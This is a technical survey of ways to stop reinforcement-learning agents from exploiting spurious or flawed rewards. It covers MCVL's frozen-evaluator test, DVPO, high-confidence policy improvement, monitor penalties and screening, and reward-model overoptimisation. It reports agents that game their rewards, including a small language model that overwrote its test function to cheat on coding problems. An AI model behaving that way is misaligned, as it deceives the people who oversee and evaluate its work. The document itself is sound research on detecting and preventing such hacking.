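The performance difference lemma gives the exact relation between the two policies. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first sources to state it for discounted returns. The lemma uses the *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q is the old policy's state-action value, and V(s) is its average return from state s. The lemma says that

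J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

This average weights each state by the *new* policy's discounted visits to it, as the version in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) makes explicit. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a form of credit assignment, since it divides the total change in value among individual actions.

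In the proof, the new policy generates the trajectory and V is the old policy's value function. On average, the advantage at step t is the reward plus γV(s_(t+1)) minus V(s_t). Discounting and summing these terms cancels every V except the first, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

In the warehouse, the first move has an advantage of 10.1 − 10 = 0.1. Staying at B has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The new policy spends 10% of its discounted time at A and 90% at B, so the change in value is

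10 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.9)) = −8,

which is correct, since the value falls from 10 to 2. The old policy spends all its time at A. Averaging over its states instead would give 10 × 0.1 = +1, and the update would look like an improvement.

A rollout avoids this mistake because it visits the new policy's states. With exact rewards and the old value function, the new policy scores 10.1 with n = 0, 9.3 with n = 1, 4.8 with n = 10 and 2.3 with n = 30. The old policy scores 10 at every n. Each extra step adds one more of the lemma's discounted advantages, so the remaining error is the sum of those beyond the end of the rollout. Here one step is enough to rank the two policies correctly, but many more are needed to show how much worse the new one is.

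A learned value function may not describe any policy exactly. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats an arbitrary function f as the exact value function for a made-up reward, which is f(s, a) minus γ times the average of f at the next state, using the action the policy would take there. If f is 9 now and averages 8 at the next state, and γ is 0.9, the made-up reward is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. If the real reward is 1, f implies a reward that is 0.8 too high for that step. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related version of the lemma for arbitrary f, which becomes the ordinary lemma when f is the true value function. An inaccurate frozen value function can thus be analysed as an accurate one for slightly wrong rewards, and the errors in those rewards matter in the states the policies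 visit.

MCVL's value function keeps learning between comparisons, but it is still somewhat out of date for the policies it scores. These policies are forecasts of where training would lead, and in the grid worlds they are 500 to 7,500 training steps ahead of the agent's current networks, depending on the task.

### How much error a policy change can cause

Small changes to a policy can accumulate over a long task. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, study language-model agents that answer questions by searching and reading. Their method returns to a saved decision, tries the original action and an alternative, and lets the same frozen policy finish both attempts. Because the agent keeps learning, the frozen policy becomes a slightly inaccurate substitute for the current one.

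They measure the difference between two policies by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the policies give to any set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most e at every decision, L decisions remain, and the final score is between 0 and 1. The two policies' values then differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^L.

To prove this, we can run both policies with their random choices matched so that they agree as often as possible. They agree at each decision with probability at least 1 − e, so they agree throughout with probability at least (1 − e)^L. Their scores are the same if they agree throughout and differ by at most 1 otherwise.

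With e = 0.02 and L = 20, the bound is 0.33. With 100 decisions it is 0.87, which is close to no guarantee. The bound applies even to a value function that was exactly right for the frozen policy. It assumes that any disagreement can turn complete success into complete failure, but many different actions lead to equally good results. Meng and colleagues update the frozen policy before every new batch, so the distance between the two policies has little time to grow.

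Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, give a similar bound for training that targets one call to a language model within a longer interaction. They first calculate the gain as if the policy changed only at that call. Updating shared parameters also changes the other calls, so they subtract √2 × R_max × √D, where R_max is the largest possible size of the final return and D is the total KL divergence at the other calls. If R_max is 1 and D is 0.01, the deduction is about 0.14, so a calculated gain of 0.2 guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.06.

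Other guarantees start from the old policy's states, because those are the ones for which data exist. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, consider a trained policy that nobody may retrain although its goals have changed. They combine its action probabilities with those of a second model that represents the new goals. Their theorem says that the gain is at least

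1/(1 − γ) × (average advantage over the old policy's states) − 2γ/(1 − γ)² × ε_A × δ.

Here δ is the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state, and ε_A is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The second term is a penalty for not knowing how often the new policy will visit each state.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. If the new policy's average advantage is 0.1 in every state, the first term is 10 and the penalty is 1,980 × δ, so the guarantee becomes negative once δ exceeds about 0.005. Hossain and colleagues measured a δ close to 1 in their experiments. They therefore treat the theorem as a qualitative description of a trade-off, in which moving further from the old policy makes its data less informative, and don't use it to predict returns.

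### A value model frozen for the whole run

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), which keeps a value function frozen throughout a language model's reinforcement learning. They compare it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. In PPO training, a fixed reward model scores complete responses, while a value function (the critic) learns alongside the policy to predict those scores from partial responses. The policy and the critic keep changing in response to each other, which can make training unstable.

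Huang and colleagues argue that the critic learns nothing new about human preferences during this process, since all its information comes from a reward model that is already fixed. They therefore train the value model in advance, on the data that would otherwise train the reward model. DVPO works in two stages:

1. The value model learns from scored responses to predict the final score after each token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes in one step. The reward is 0 until the last token, which receives the score of the whole response. Temporal-difference learning carries that score back to earlier tokens.
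2. The researchers freeze the value model and train the policy with PPO's usual limit on updates. The value model's output for each token takes the place of the advantage, and training no longer uses a separate reward model.

In one example, the question wrongly implies that Beijing is an island. The value model gives 0.21 to "not" in a response that says Beijing is not an island, and −0.62 to "is" in a response that says it is one. A reward model would give each response only one score.

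MCVL uses its frozen evaluator to decide whether to admit an update that came from ordinary training, and keeps it fixed for one comparison. DVPO instead uses its frozen value model to produce the training signal, so training directly rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors throughout the run.

Along with the partial response, the value model receives sample questions and answers from the policy. These samples are meant to keep the model useful as the policy changes, since it can in principle use them to predict how that policy would continue. Huang and colleagues also argue that rewards in open-ended tasks are mostly independent of the policy, since a correct answer is equally correct whichever model wrote it. This is reasonable for a complete answer, but the value of a partial one, such as the first half of a proof, depends on whether the policy can finish it.

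On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses, DVPO beat PPO in every comparison.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
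| Llama 3 8B Base, after supervised training | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, after supervised training | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

DVPO has a clear advantage over PPO for the two instruction-tuned models. For the 8B base model, the advantage is very small, and the results support only the claim that DVPO matches PPO. These benchmarks measure general response quality and do not test for reward hacking.

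Freezing the value model also reduced the memory and time needed for training, because DVPO trains only one network while PPO trains two. Memory use fell by 23% and time per training step by 32% with the 8B base model, and by 34% and 44% with a 3B model. With the 8B model, DVPO also reached its best performance sooner, after about 800 steps instead of PPO's 1,250.

Huang and colleagues then tested how often each value model scored the better of two responses higher. On held-out data, the frozen model based on Llama 3 8B did so 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic at the end of training. On prompts from another dataset, the frozen model's accuracy fell to 63.3%, still above the critic's 57.5%.

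This is weaker evidence about staleness than it may seem. The responses came from existing datasets, not from the DVPO policy late in its training, so the test does not show how well the frozen model scores the policy it helped train. PPO's critic is also at a disadvantage, because it learns to predict the scores of its own policy's responses but here had to rank responses from other models.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. It shows that the frozen value model and a value function derived from the reward model produce nearly the same policy updates if both are close to the true values of the current policy. But the proof assumes that the frozen model stays close to those values as the policy changes.

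The KL penalty that Huang and colleagues used in training and the fairly short runs probably helped. In principle, even a small change in the policy could matter. For a 500-token response scored between 0 and 1, the bound from Meng and colleagues allows the value to change by as much as 0.39 when the total variation distance is only 0.001 at each token. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed value model doesn't adapt to the policy and may fail when conditions change a lot during training. It also can't make full use of human feedback that arrives after the freeze, and they suggest periodic updates as future work.

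## Testing an update before the agent learns from it

Ordinary off-policy training stores every transition in the replay buffer, but MCVL first tests any transition with a surprising reward. It makes two temporary copies of the learner, trains one with the transition and one without it, and scores both with the agent's current reward model and value function. MCVL stores the transition only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

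In the theoretical work of Everitt and colleagues, the realistic agent is assumed to know which policy a modification would install. MCVL removes this assumption by training a copy of the agent to estimate the resulting policy.

### The procedure

Opryshko and colleagues add the test to two standard learners. DDQN estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the best one, which suits grid worlds with a few possible moves. TD3 also trains a separate policy network, because a robot's motors can take any of a continuous range of settings. Before testing starts, the reward model and value function train on a seed dataset that contains no hacking. After that, each new transition goes through these steps:

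1. The agent acts as the base learner normally would and observes the reward and the next state.
2. MCVL compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold δ_r, the transition goes straight into the buffer.
3. Otherwise, MCVL copies the learner's networks twice and trains each copy for l steps on data from the buffer. One copy also trains on the new transition.
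4. MCVL freezes the agent's current reward model and value function and uses them to score both trained copies, with k rollouts of n steps for each.
5. If the copy that trained on the transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores lower, MCVL discards the transition and restarts the environment.
6. The real agent takes one ordinary training step on a batch from the buffer. This step updates the reward model as well as the value function and policy.

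The evaluator is frozen only during step 4. It learns from admitted transitions in step 6, so each one can slightly change the evaluator used in later comparisons. Neither network trains on rejected transitions, so after a rejection the reward model still predicts no bonus, and the same bonus triggers a new test each time the agent finds it.

The default settings for the grid worlds are l = 5,000, n = 30 and k = 20. The threshold δ_r is 0.05, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1. Ordinary sampling would include the new transition only about 16 times in 5,000 steps. Opryshko and colleagues instead add it to every batch, so that the result doesn't depend on how often the copy draws it. Their pseudocode specifies this procedure for deterministic environments. If outcomes were random, a copy that saw one lucky transition in every batch might learn to expect that outcome every time.

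### One bonus in two versions of Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues designed a small grid world, Box Moving, to make these decisions easy to follow. The agent moves up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in that direction. The intended task is to move the box up, which the agent can do by alternating between two up-arrows. When the box reaches the top, it returns to the centre so the task can continue.

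The agent first trains for 1,000 steps in a version called Safe, which has no spurious reward. It then moves to a version called Full, where a faulty reward system gives the agent +5 each time it presses a cell at the bottom. To keep collecting this bonus, the agent has to use down-arrows, which move the box the wrong way.

Suppose the agent presses the cell for the first time while exploring. The reward model was trained only on data from Safe, so it doesn't predict the bonus, and the difference between the predicted and actual reward triggers a test. In this task, each copy trains for 500 steps. The copy that trains on the +5 learns to return to the cell repeatedly, while the other copy keeps moving the box up.

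Pressing the cell does increase the observed reward, so what the first copy learned is correct. But its score is based on predicted rewards, and the frozen reward model predicts no bonus, so the score reflects only the effect of moving the box down. If the frozen evaluator gives this policy −4 and the other policy 6, for example, MCVL discards the transition, and the agent's own networks never learn that pressing the cell increases the observed reward.

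In the No-Hack version, the +5 comes from a cell at the top, and collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The reward is just as surprising and triggers the same test. The copy that trains on the bonus learns to collect it while still moving the box up. The frozen evaluator's score doesn't include the bonus, but it doesn't drop when the policy collects it either. If both policies score 6, the transition enters the buffer. MCVL admitted every transition in this version and learned the same policy as an agent trained on the intended reward.

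MCVL therefore tests whether learning from a reward would lower the agent's score under the current evaluator, not whether the reward is legitimate. Accepting ties matters because a rule that required strict improvement, like Hibbard's, would reject a harmless bonus that left the score at 6. Once the bonus is in the buffer, the reward model starts to learn it, so the same +5 can have no effect on the scores in one comparison and raise a policy's score in a later one.

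### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They added a spurious source of reward to each robot simulation.

| Task | Spurious source of reward | Intended objective | Seed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays +5, which the agent collects by moving the box down | Move the box up | A version without the cell |
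| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut through a punishment cell whose cost depends on whether a supervisor is present | Reach the goal, with the same penalty for the cell at all times | A version with the supervisor always present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Keep the real tomatoes watered | A version without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area | A version without the switch |
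| Reacher | A hidden button that pays +50 | Move the arm's tip to the target with little effort | Random actions |
| Ant | A sensor fault that adds ten times the contact force when a four-legged robot hits the ground hard at speed | Move forward and stay upright | Random actions |
| HalfCheetah | A sensor fault that pays a bonus when the robot's front tip is low at high speed | Run forward with little effort | Random actions |

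The grid worlds need special seed data because an agent that explores at random soon finds the hacks. For the robots, data from random actions is enough, since such actions rarely trigger a bonus. For instance, they are unlikely to hold Reacher's arm over the button for 15 steps. In the experiments, TD3 found the button when an episode placed the target inside the button's region by chance, so the arm triggered the bonus while reaching the target. MCVL filtered out the transitions that triggered the bonus.

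The researchers compared MCVL with three other agents:

- the base learner, which trains on the observed reward without any test;
- an oracle, which uses the same learning algorithm but trains on the intended reward;
- a frozen policy, which stops learning after pretraining.

All the agents started from the same pretrained networks and data, and each ran with 10 random seeds. The base learners pursued the spurious rewards and got worse at the intended objective. By the end, MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on all seven tasks, although it never had access to the intended reward. The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so MCVL wasn't avoiding hacks just by keeping its pretrained behaviour.

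In three grid worlds (Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering), MCVL reached good performance faster than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that rejecting transitions that would cause large changes in behaviour early in training acts as a kind of curriculum.

The robot results are a little less clear. In HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly below the oracle's, though within the margin of error. Opryshko and colleagues think MCVL may sometimes have rejected legitimate transitions, or lost experience because the environment restarts after each rejection. In Ant, even the base learner didn't benefit from chasing the bonus. Its return in evaluation was lower than the oracle's, although the oracle received no bonus. The researchers suspect that behaviour built around high contact forces is too brittle to learn reliably. Some of MCVL's advantage in Ant may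 therefore come from more stable learning rather than from resisting a hack that would have raised its return.

The comparison also doesn't show how often the test is necessary. On five of the seven tasks, an agent that tested no updates and trained on the predictions of a permanently frozen reward model did as well as the oracle.

The results also depend heavily on the seed data. To build the Safe versions of the grid worlds, the researchers had to know what each hack was and remove it. A developer who doesn't know where the flaw is can't be sure that the seed data excludes it. Opryshko and colleagues suggest simpler tasks, filtered trajectories or human demonstrations as other sources of seed data, but don't test them.

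The test also became less reliable when the real task differed from the seed data. In one variant of Absent Supervisor, the researchers removed two walls after pretraining. This opened a route around the punishment cell that was shorter than the old detour, though the route through the cell was still the fastest. MCVL could learn the new route, but it rejected hacking transitions less consistently than before.

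### Why the world model must not be fooled

In Tomato Watering, reaching the bucket changes the agent's observations so that every cell appears to contain a watered tomato. The observed reward rises while the real tomatoes dry out.

A reward model trained without the bucket correctly learns that watered tomatoes are good. If a scoring rollout uses the agent's own observations, a policy that goes to the bucket produces a long series of states in which the tomatoes appear watered. Freezing the reward model doesn't stop this hack from passing the test, because the model gives high rewards to all of these false observations.

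Opryshko and colleagues therefore used a transition model that tracks the true state of the tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. In the model's rollouts, the policy that goes to the bucket leaves tomatoes dry and gets a low score. MCVL prevented hacking in this task only when it used such a model.

Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the environment has the same aim. The model is difficult to get, and in this experiment the researchers supplied it. The result therefore shows that the test works once someone has solved the problem of deceptive observations. An agent that learned its world model from the same observations might well wrongly learn that the bucket waters tomatoes.

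### What failed without each part

Opryshko and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure, mostly in Box Moving, to see what each part contributes. They had added some parts because an early version failed without them.

MCVL forecasts many training steps ahead because a single step hardly changes the policy, so comparing policies one step apart did not reliably prevent hacking. Over more steps, one surprising reward can change the copy's behaviour, so the difference in score generally grows with the number of steps, l. With too few steps, MCVL missed some harmful transitions, and the agent still learned the hack, though more slowly. To choose l, the researchers suggest adding an artificial transition that changes the best policy and counting how many steps the learner needs to adopt that policy.

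The first version of the test trained only one copy of the policy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. This failed because the copy had trained for longer. Suppose the current policy scores 5. Another 5,000 steps on the existing data would raise its score to 8, but the same training with a hacking transition would raise it only to 6. The transition would seem to help because 6 is higher than 5, even though the policy would have scored 8 without it. Comparing the copy with a second one, trained for just as long without the transition, separates the transition's effect from that of the extra training.

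Without pretraining, MCVL did no better than DDQN, because an evaluator with no hack-free data has no basis for distinguishing a spurious reward from progress on the task. But after only 100 steps of pretraining in Safe, some seeds avoided hacking, and after 300 steps all of them did, even though most had not yet learned the best policy there. The evaluator only has to rank the two copies correctly, which can be easier than performing the task well.

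Discarding every transition with a surprising reward takes much less compute than forecasting, but it removed legitimate information along with the hacks, and the agent never reached the best performance. A reward model with little training is often wrong about useful rewards too, and discarding those rewards prevents it from correcting its errors. With the forecast, the agent can keep a transition with a surprising reward if learning from it does no harm, as in the No-Hack version.

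Short rollouts can favour a hacking policy that stays put, so the robot tasks use full-episode rollouts, which are 1,000 steps for Ant and HalfCheetah and 50 for Reacher.

Restarting the environment after a rejection keeps MCVL from accepting a second hacking transition that follows the rejected one. If the agent carried on from the state it had reached, it might experience another hacking transition that starts there. The buffer would contain no transition leading into that state, because MCVL discarded it. A copy could therefore learn that the second transition gives high reward, but not how to get there from the beginning of an episode. Its policy would stay the same in the scoring rollouts, and MCVL would accept the second transition. Opryshko and colleagues saw this happen and began restarting after every rejection. They suggest that in practice one could return the agent to a safe state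 or switch off learning until the episode ends.

In Rocks and Diamonds, each copy must also collect fresh experience from the transition model during its 7,500 training steps. Otherwise it can learn only from situations the agent has already met. The researchers found that the fresh data made hacks easier to detect.

### What the test costs

Each test takes 2l training updates and 2kn rollout steps, because both copies have to be trained and scored. With the default grid-world settings, that is 10,000 updates and 1,200 rollout steps. A single test needs as many updates as the agent's whole 10,000-step training run in the Full environment.

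The numbers are larger for the simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which use l = 10,000 and k = 100. One test takes 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps, so five tests use as many steps as the million-step training run. This is manageable in a simulator, but a physical robot couldn't practise this much, and some of its rollouts would carry out the hack. The robot would need to practise in a learned model of its environment, which Opryshko and colleagues tried only in Box Moving.

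The threshold δ_r reduces training time by limiting tests to surprising rewards. With this threshold, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3 alone.

| Task | TD3 | MCVL | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8× |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0× |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2× |

These are averages per seed on one eighth of an Nvidia H100 GPU. The differences mostly reflect how often surprising rewards triggered the test. Testing every transition would be infeasible for Ant. If 20,000 forecast updates take 2% as long as a million ordinary training steps, each test would take about 1.4 minutes, and a million tests would take two and a half years.

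In Box Moving, where testing every transition is feasible, doing so worked about as well as testing only the surprising ones. However, Opryshko and colleagues note that a hack triggers a test only if its reward exceeds the predicted reward by more than δ_r. With a threshold of 0.05, a spurious bonus of 0.04 on every step would enter the buffer without being tested. At γ = 0.95, that bonus adds up to 0.8, which is close to the largest reward the agent can get in one step.

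### Noise in the comparison

When the environment is random, a policy's score varies between sets of rollouts. Opryshko and colleagues pair the two copies by giving them the same start states and random seeds in the rollouts, and the same seeds for selecting training batches.

Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of a single rollout's score. The average of k rollouts then has a variance of at most σ²/k. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If pairing makes the two scores tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive, so the variance of the difference is at most

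2σ²/k.

This limit doesn't depend on l. Longer forecasts tend to widen the gap between a hacking policy and its alternative without adding noise to the rollouts, so they make the gap easier to detect.

In the earlier case, σ is 2 and 20 independent rollouts per policy leave the difference with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the noise is roughly normal, a transition that would lower the true score by 0.63 still passes about 16% of the time. With 100 rollouts per policy, it passes about 1% of the time.

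Even a 1% chance of accepting a hacking transition can matter, because the agent may encounter the same hack repeatedly. After 50 independent tests at 1% each, the chance that at least one hacking transition has passed is about 40%. More rollouts also don't reduce systematic errors in the evaluator. Those errors are covered by the earlier limit of 2ε on the harm from one accepted update.

MCVL has no safety margin against noise, because it accepts the transition whenever the estimated score is at least as high. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a stricter method. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm may propose a new policy only if the chance of it falling below the minimum is at most δ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

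The algorithm uses trajectories that earlier policies produced. It uses one fifth of them to search for a promising candidate policy and keeps the other four fifths for a single test of that candidate. Separate data are necessary because a search through many policies will tend to find one that happens to look good on the data used in the search. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 10%.

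Thomas and colleagues evaluate a new policy on old trajectories using importance sampling, which weights each trajectory's return by how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same actions. If the old policy gave every action a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives each 0.8, a two-step trajectory gets a weight of 1.6² = 2.56, and a 20-step trajectory gets about 12,000. A few heavily weighted trajectories can dominate the average, so the estimate may be very uncertain even with a lot of data.

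The algorithm then computes a lower limit on the new policy's performance and compares it with the user's minimum. Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing this limit. A concentration inequality needs no extra assumptions but gives a very conservative limit. A t-test assumes the average is roughly normally distributed. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times. It usually gives the tightest limit, but its error rate can exceed δ for some distributions.

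On Mountain Car, a standard control task, no change passed the concentration-inequality test with 50 trajectories, but safe improvements passed with 900. When the method repeatedly collected data and improved the policy, improvements could pass the bootstrap test after as few as 50 trajectories. With δ set to 5%, fewer than 0.6% of approvals on Mountain Car were mistakes, and there were no mistakes in a grid world or in a marketing task built from a company's data.

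Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's upper limit on the chance of at least one mistake over k tests from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, the limit is 50% after 10 tests and 100% after 20, which guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the true limit may be lower, but the tests share training data, so one can't simply treat them as independent.

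Requiring the same confidence in MCVL would block most learning, because it makes many small decisions and each would have to clear a strict margin. In the example with σ = 2 and 20 rollouts, a 5% error rate would require the new policy to score about 1.04 higher. A transition that raised the true score by 0.5 would pass only about a fifth of the time, and a harmless one that left it unchanged would pass 5% of the time. Keeping the chance of any error across 1,000 tests below 5% would require a lead of about 2.5.

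The two methods also protect against different errors. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm guards against mistaking luck for improvement, but it measures improvement by the observed reward. In Box Moving, the bottom cell reliably brings a higher observed return, so with enough data the algorithm would accept the hack with high confidence. MCVL can reject it because the frozen reward model doesn't predict the bonus.

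### Rejecting or penalising

MCVL discards rejected transitions. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping each rejected transition and replacing its reward with a large negative number, so that the agent would learn to avoid the hack. They found this less effective than discarding the transitions.

Penalising harmful transitions discourages the hack but also weakens MCVL's test for it. The test works because the copy that trains on a harmful transition learns the hack and then scores badly. Penalised transitions build up in the buffer, and both copies train on them. When the agent later finds the +5 again, the copy that trains on it also trains on many examples in which pressing the cell was penalised. That copy may not learn the hack. If it doesn't, the two copies score about the same and the new +5 transition enters the buffer.

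Penalties have done better in some language-model training. Developers often have the model write a group of responses to each prompt and reward each response relative to the group's average. A monitor flags responses that look like hacks. The monitor can be a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) or another language model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes two ways to use the flags. A penalty subtracts reward from flagged responses, while screening leaves them out of the calculation so that they have no direct effect on the update.

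One set of experiments compared these options on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model was rewarded for solving programming problems, but a loophole let its answers overwrite the function that ran the tests. With no intervention, it ended up cheating on about 79% of problems. Penalties kept the rate near zero when the monitor was perfectly accurate, and screening kept it at 0.9%. Across all monitors, including less accurate ones, four screened runs and one penalised run ended with cheating rates above 20%. But screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised models at the same monitor accuracy. Each condition had only three runs, and results varied a lot between them.

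Screening was less effective than penalties, partly because it removed only the responses that counted as hacks. Some responses solved the problem correctly but also redefined the test function. These still earned the full reward, so the agent could learn to redefine the function more often, and outright cheating rose as well. Penalties directly made the cheating responses less likely.

Screening also leaves less data to learn from. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, when screening removes many responses, some groups have too few left for a useful comparison, which effectively shrinks the training batch. Any hack the monitor misses then has more influence on the update. MCVL has less of this problem because it draws a full batch from the replay buffer even after rejecting a new transition.

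Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the hacks that the monitor misses. The coding environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* gives a reward of 3 for a correct solution, and the researchers tried penalties of half, equal and double that size. Suppose a response also earns 0.5 for correct formatting, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks. With a penalty of 3, a caught hack earns 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5, so the average is

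0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so training still favours hacking over honest failure. Doubling the penalty lowers the average reward for a hack to −1.9. But a correct solution that the monitor flags by mistake then earns −2.5 instead of 3.5, and training discourages everything in it, including the good code. If the monitor screened out that solution instead, the model would only lose one useful example.

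Removing hacks from a language model's training data can work well if it happens early enough. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several interventions on a test task with a known loophole. In one, the researchers removed every hacking example from the supervised training data before reinforcement learning began. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model's true reward reached about 0.78. A flat penalty during reinforcement learning also let the true reward recover and continue improving. Both methods need a reliable way to identify hacks, but filtering needs it only once, for a fixed set of examples, while penalties need it throughout training. The examples left after filtering serve a similar purpose to MCVL's seed data, since both give the learner a start without the hack.

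These findings are consistent with the result in Box Moving because the detectors work differently. A monitor examines a finished response, so penalising earlier hacks doesn't directly stop it from detecting the next one. MCVL has to predict how the agent would behave after learning from a transition, which it can do only while its copies can still learn the hack.

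## How errors in the frozen evaluator are exploited

Rejecting or penalising a hack works only if the evaluator gives the hack a low score. Every learned evaluator scores some bad behaviour too high, and freezing it preserves those errors. The harm they cause depends largely on how strongly training selects for high scores.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 equally good responses, and each score has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average, because it belongs to the response with the largest positive error.

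If true quality and the evaluator's errors both vary between responses with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring response scores about 3.5 above the average response, but its true quality is only about 1.8 above, so half of the apparent gain is error. Selection still improves true quality, and with errors like these, choosing from more responses continues to improve it.

True quality falls when the highest scores come mostly from the evaluator's errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the evaluator to score it above every ordinary response, even though its true quality is 2 below average.

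| Responses to choose from | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.4 |

The evaluator is the same in all three rows, and a test on ordinary responses would barely detect the flaw. Even scoring the flawed response 12 too high raises the average size of the errors only from 0.80 to 0.81.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that optimising against a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is how far the trained policy's intended return falls short of the best achievable. Training error is an average over the inputs in the reward model's data. Optimising a policy changes which inputs occur, so an error that was too rare to matter in that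 average can end up affecting most of what the policy does.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and then falls. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised policies against those models and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward follows

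d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n means generating n responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The coefficient a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that benefit. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 at about n = 148.

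| d | KL divergence | n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Someone who sees only the learned reward model's scores can't locate the peak, because those scores keep rising after it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It bends down more gradually because log d grows more slowly than d.

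Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an equally clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

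σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Let p be the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The limit in K exists because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the few best responses. The limit in M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about responses outside them, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

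With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data limit is 4.2. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues also construct policies that come within a constant factor of the bound. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), which allows about 2.3 more KL divergence for ten times the data. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

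The bound levels off as K increases and never falls, so it shows where further optimisation stops helping but not why the true reward then declines. That decline requires errors like the flawed response in the earlier example, which become more common among the winners as selection gets stronger.

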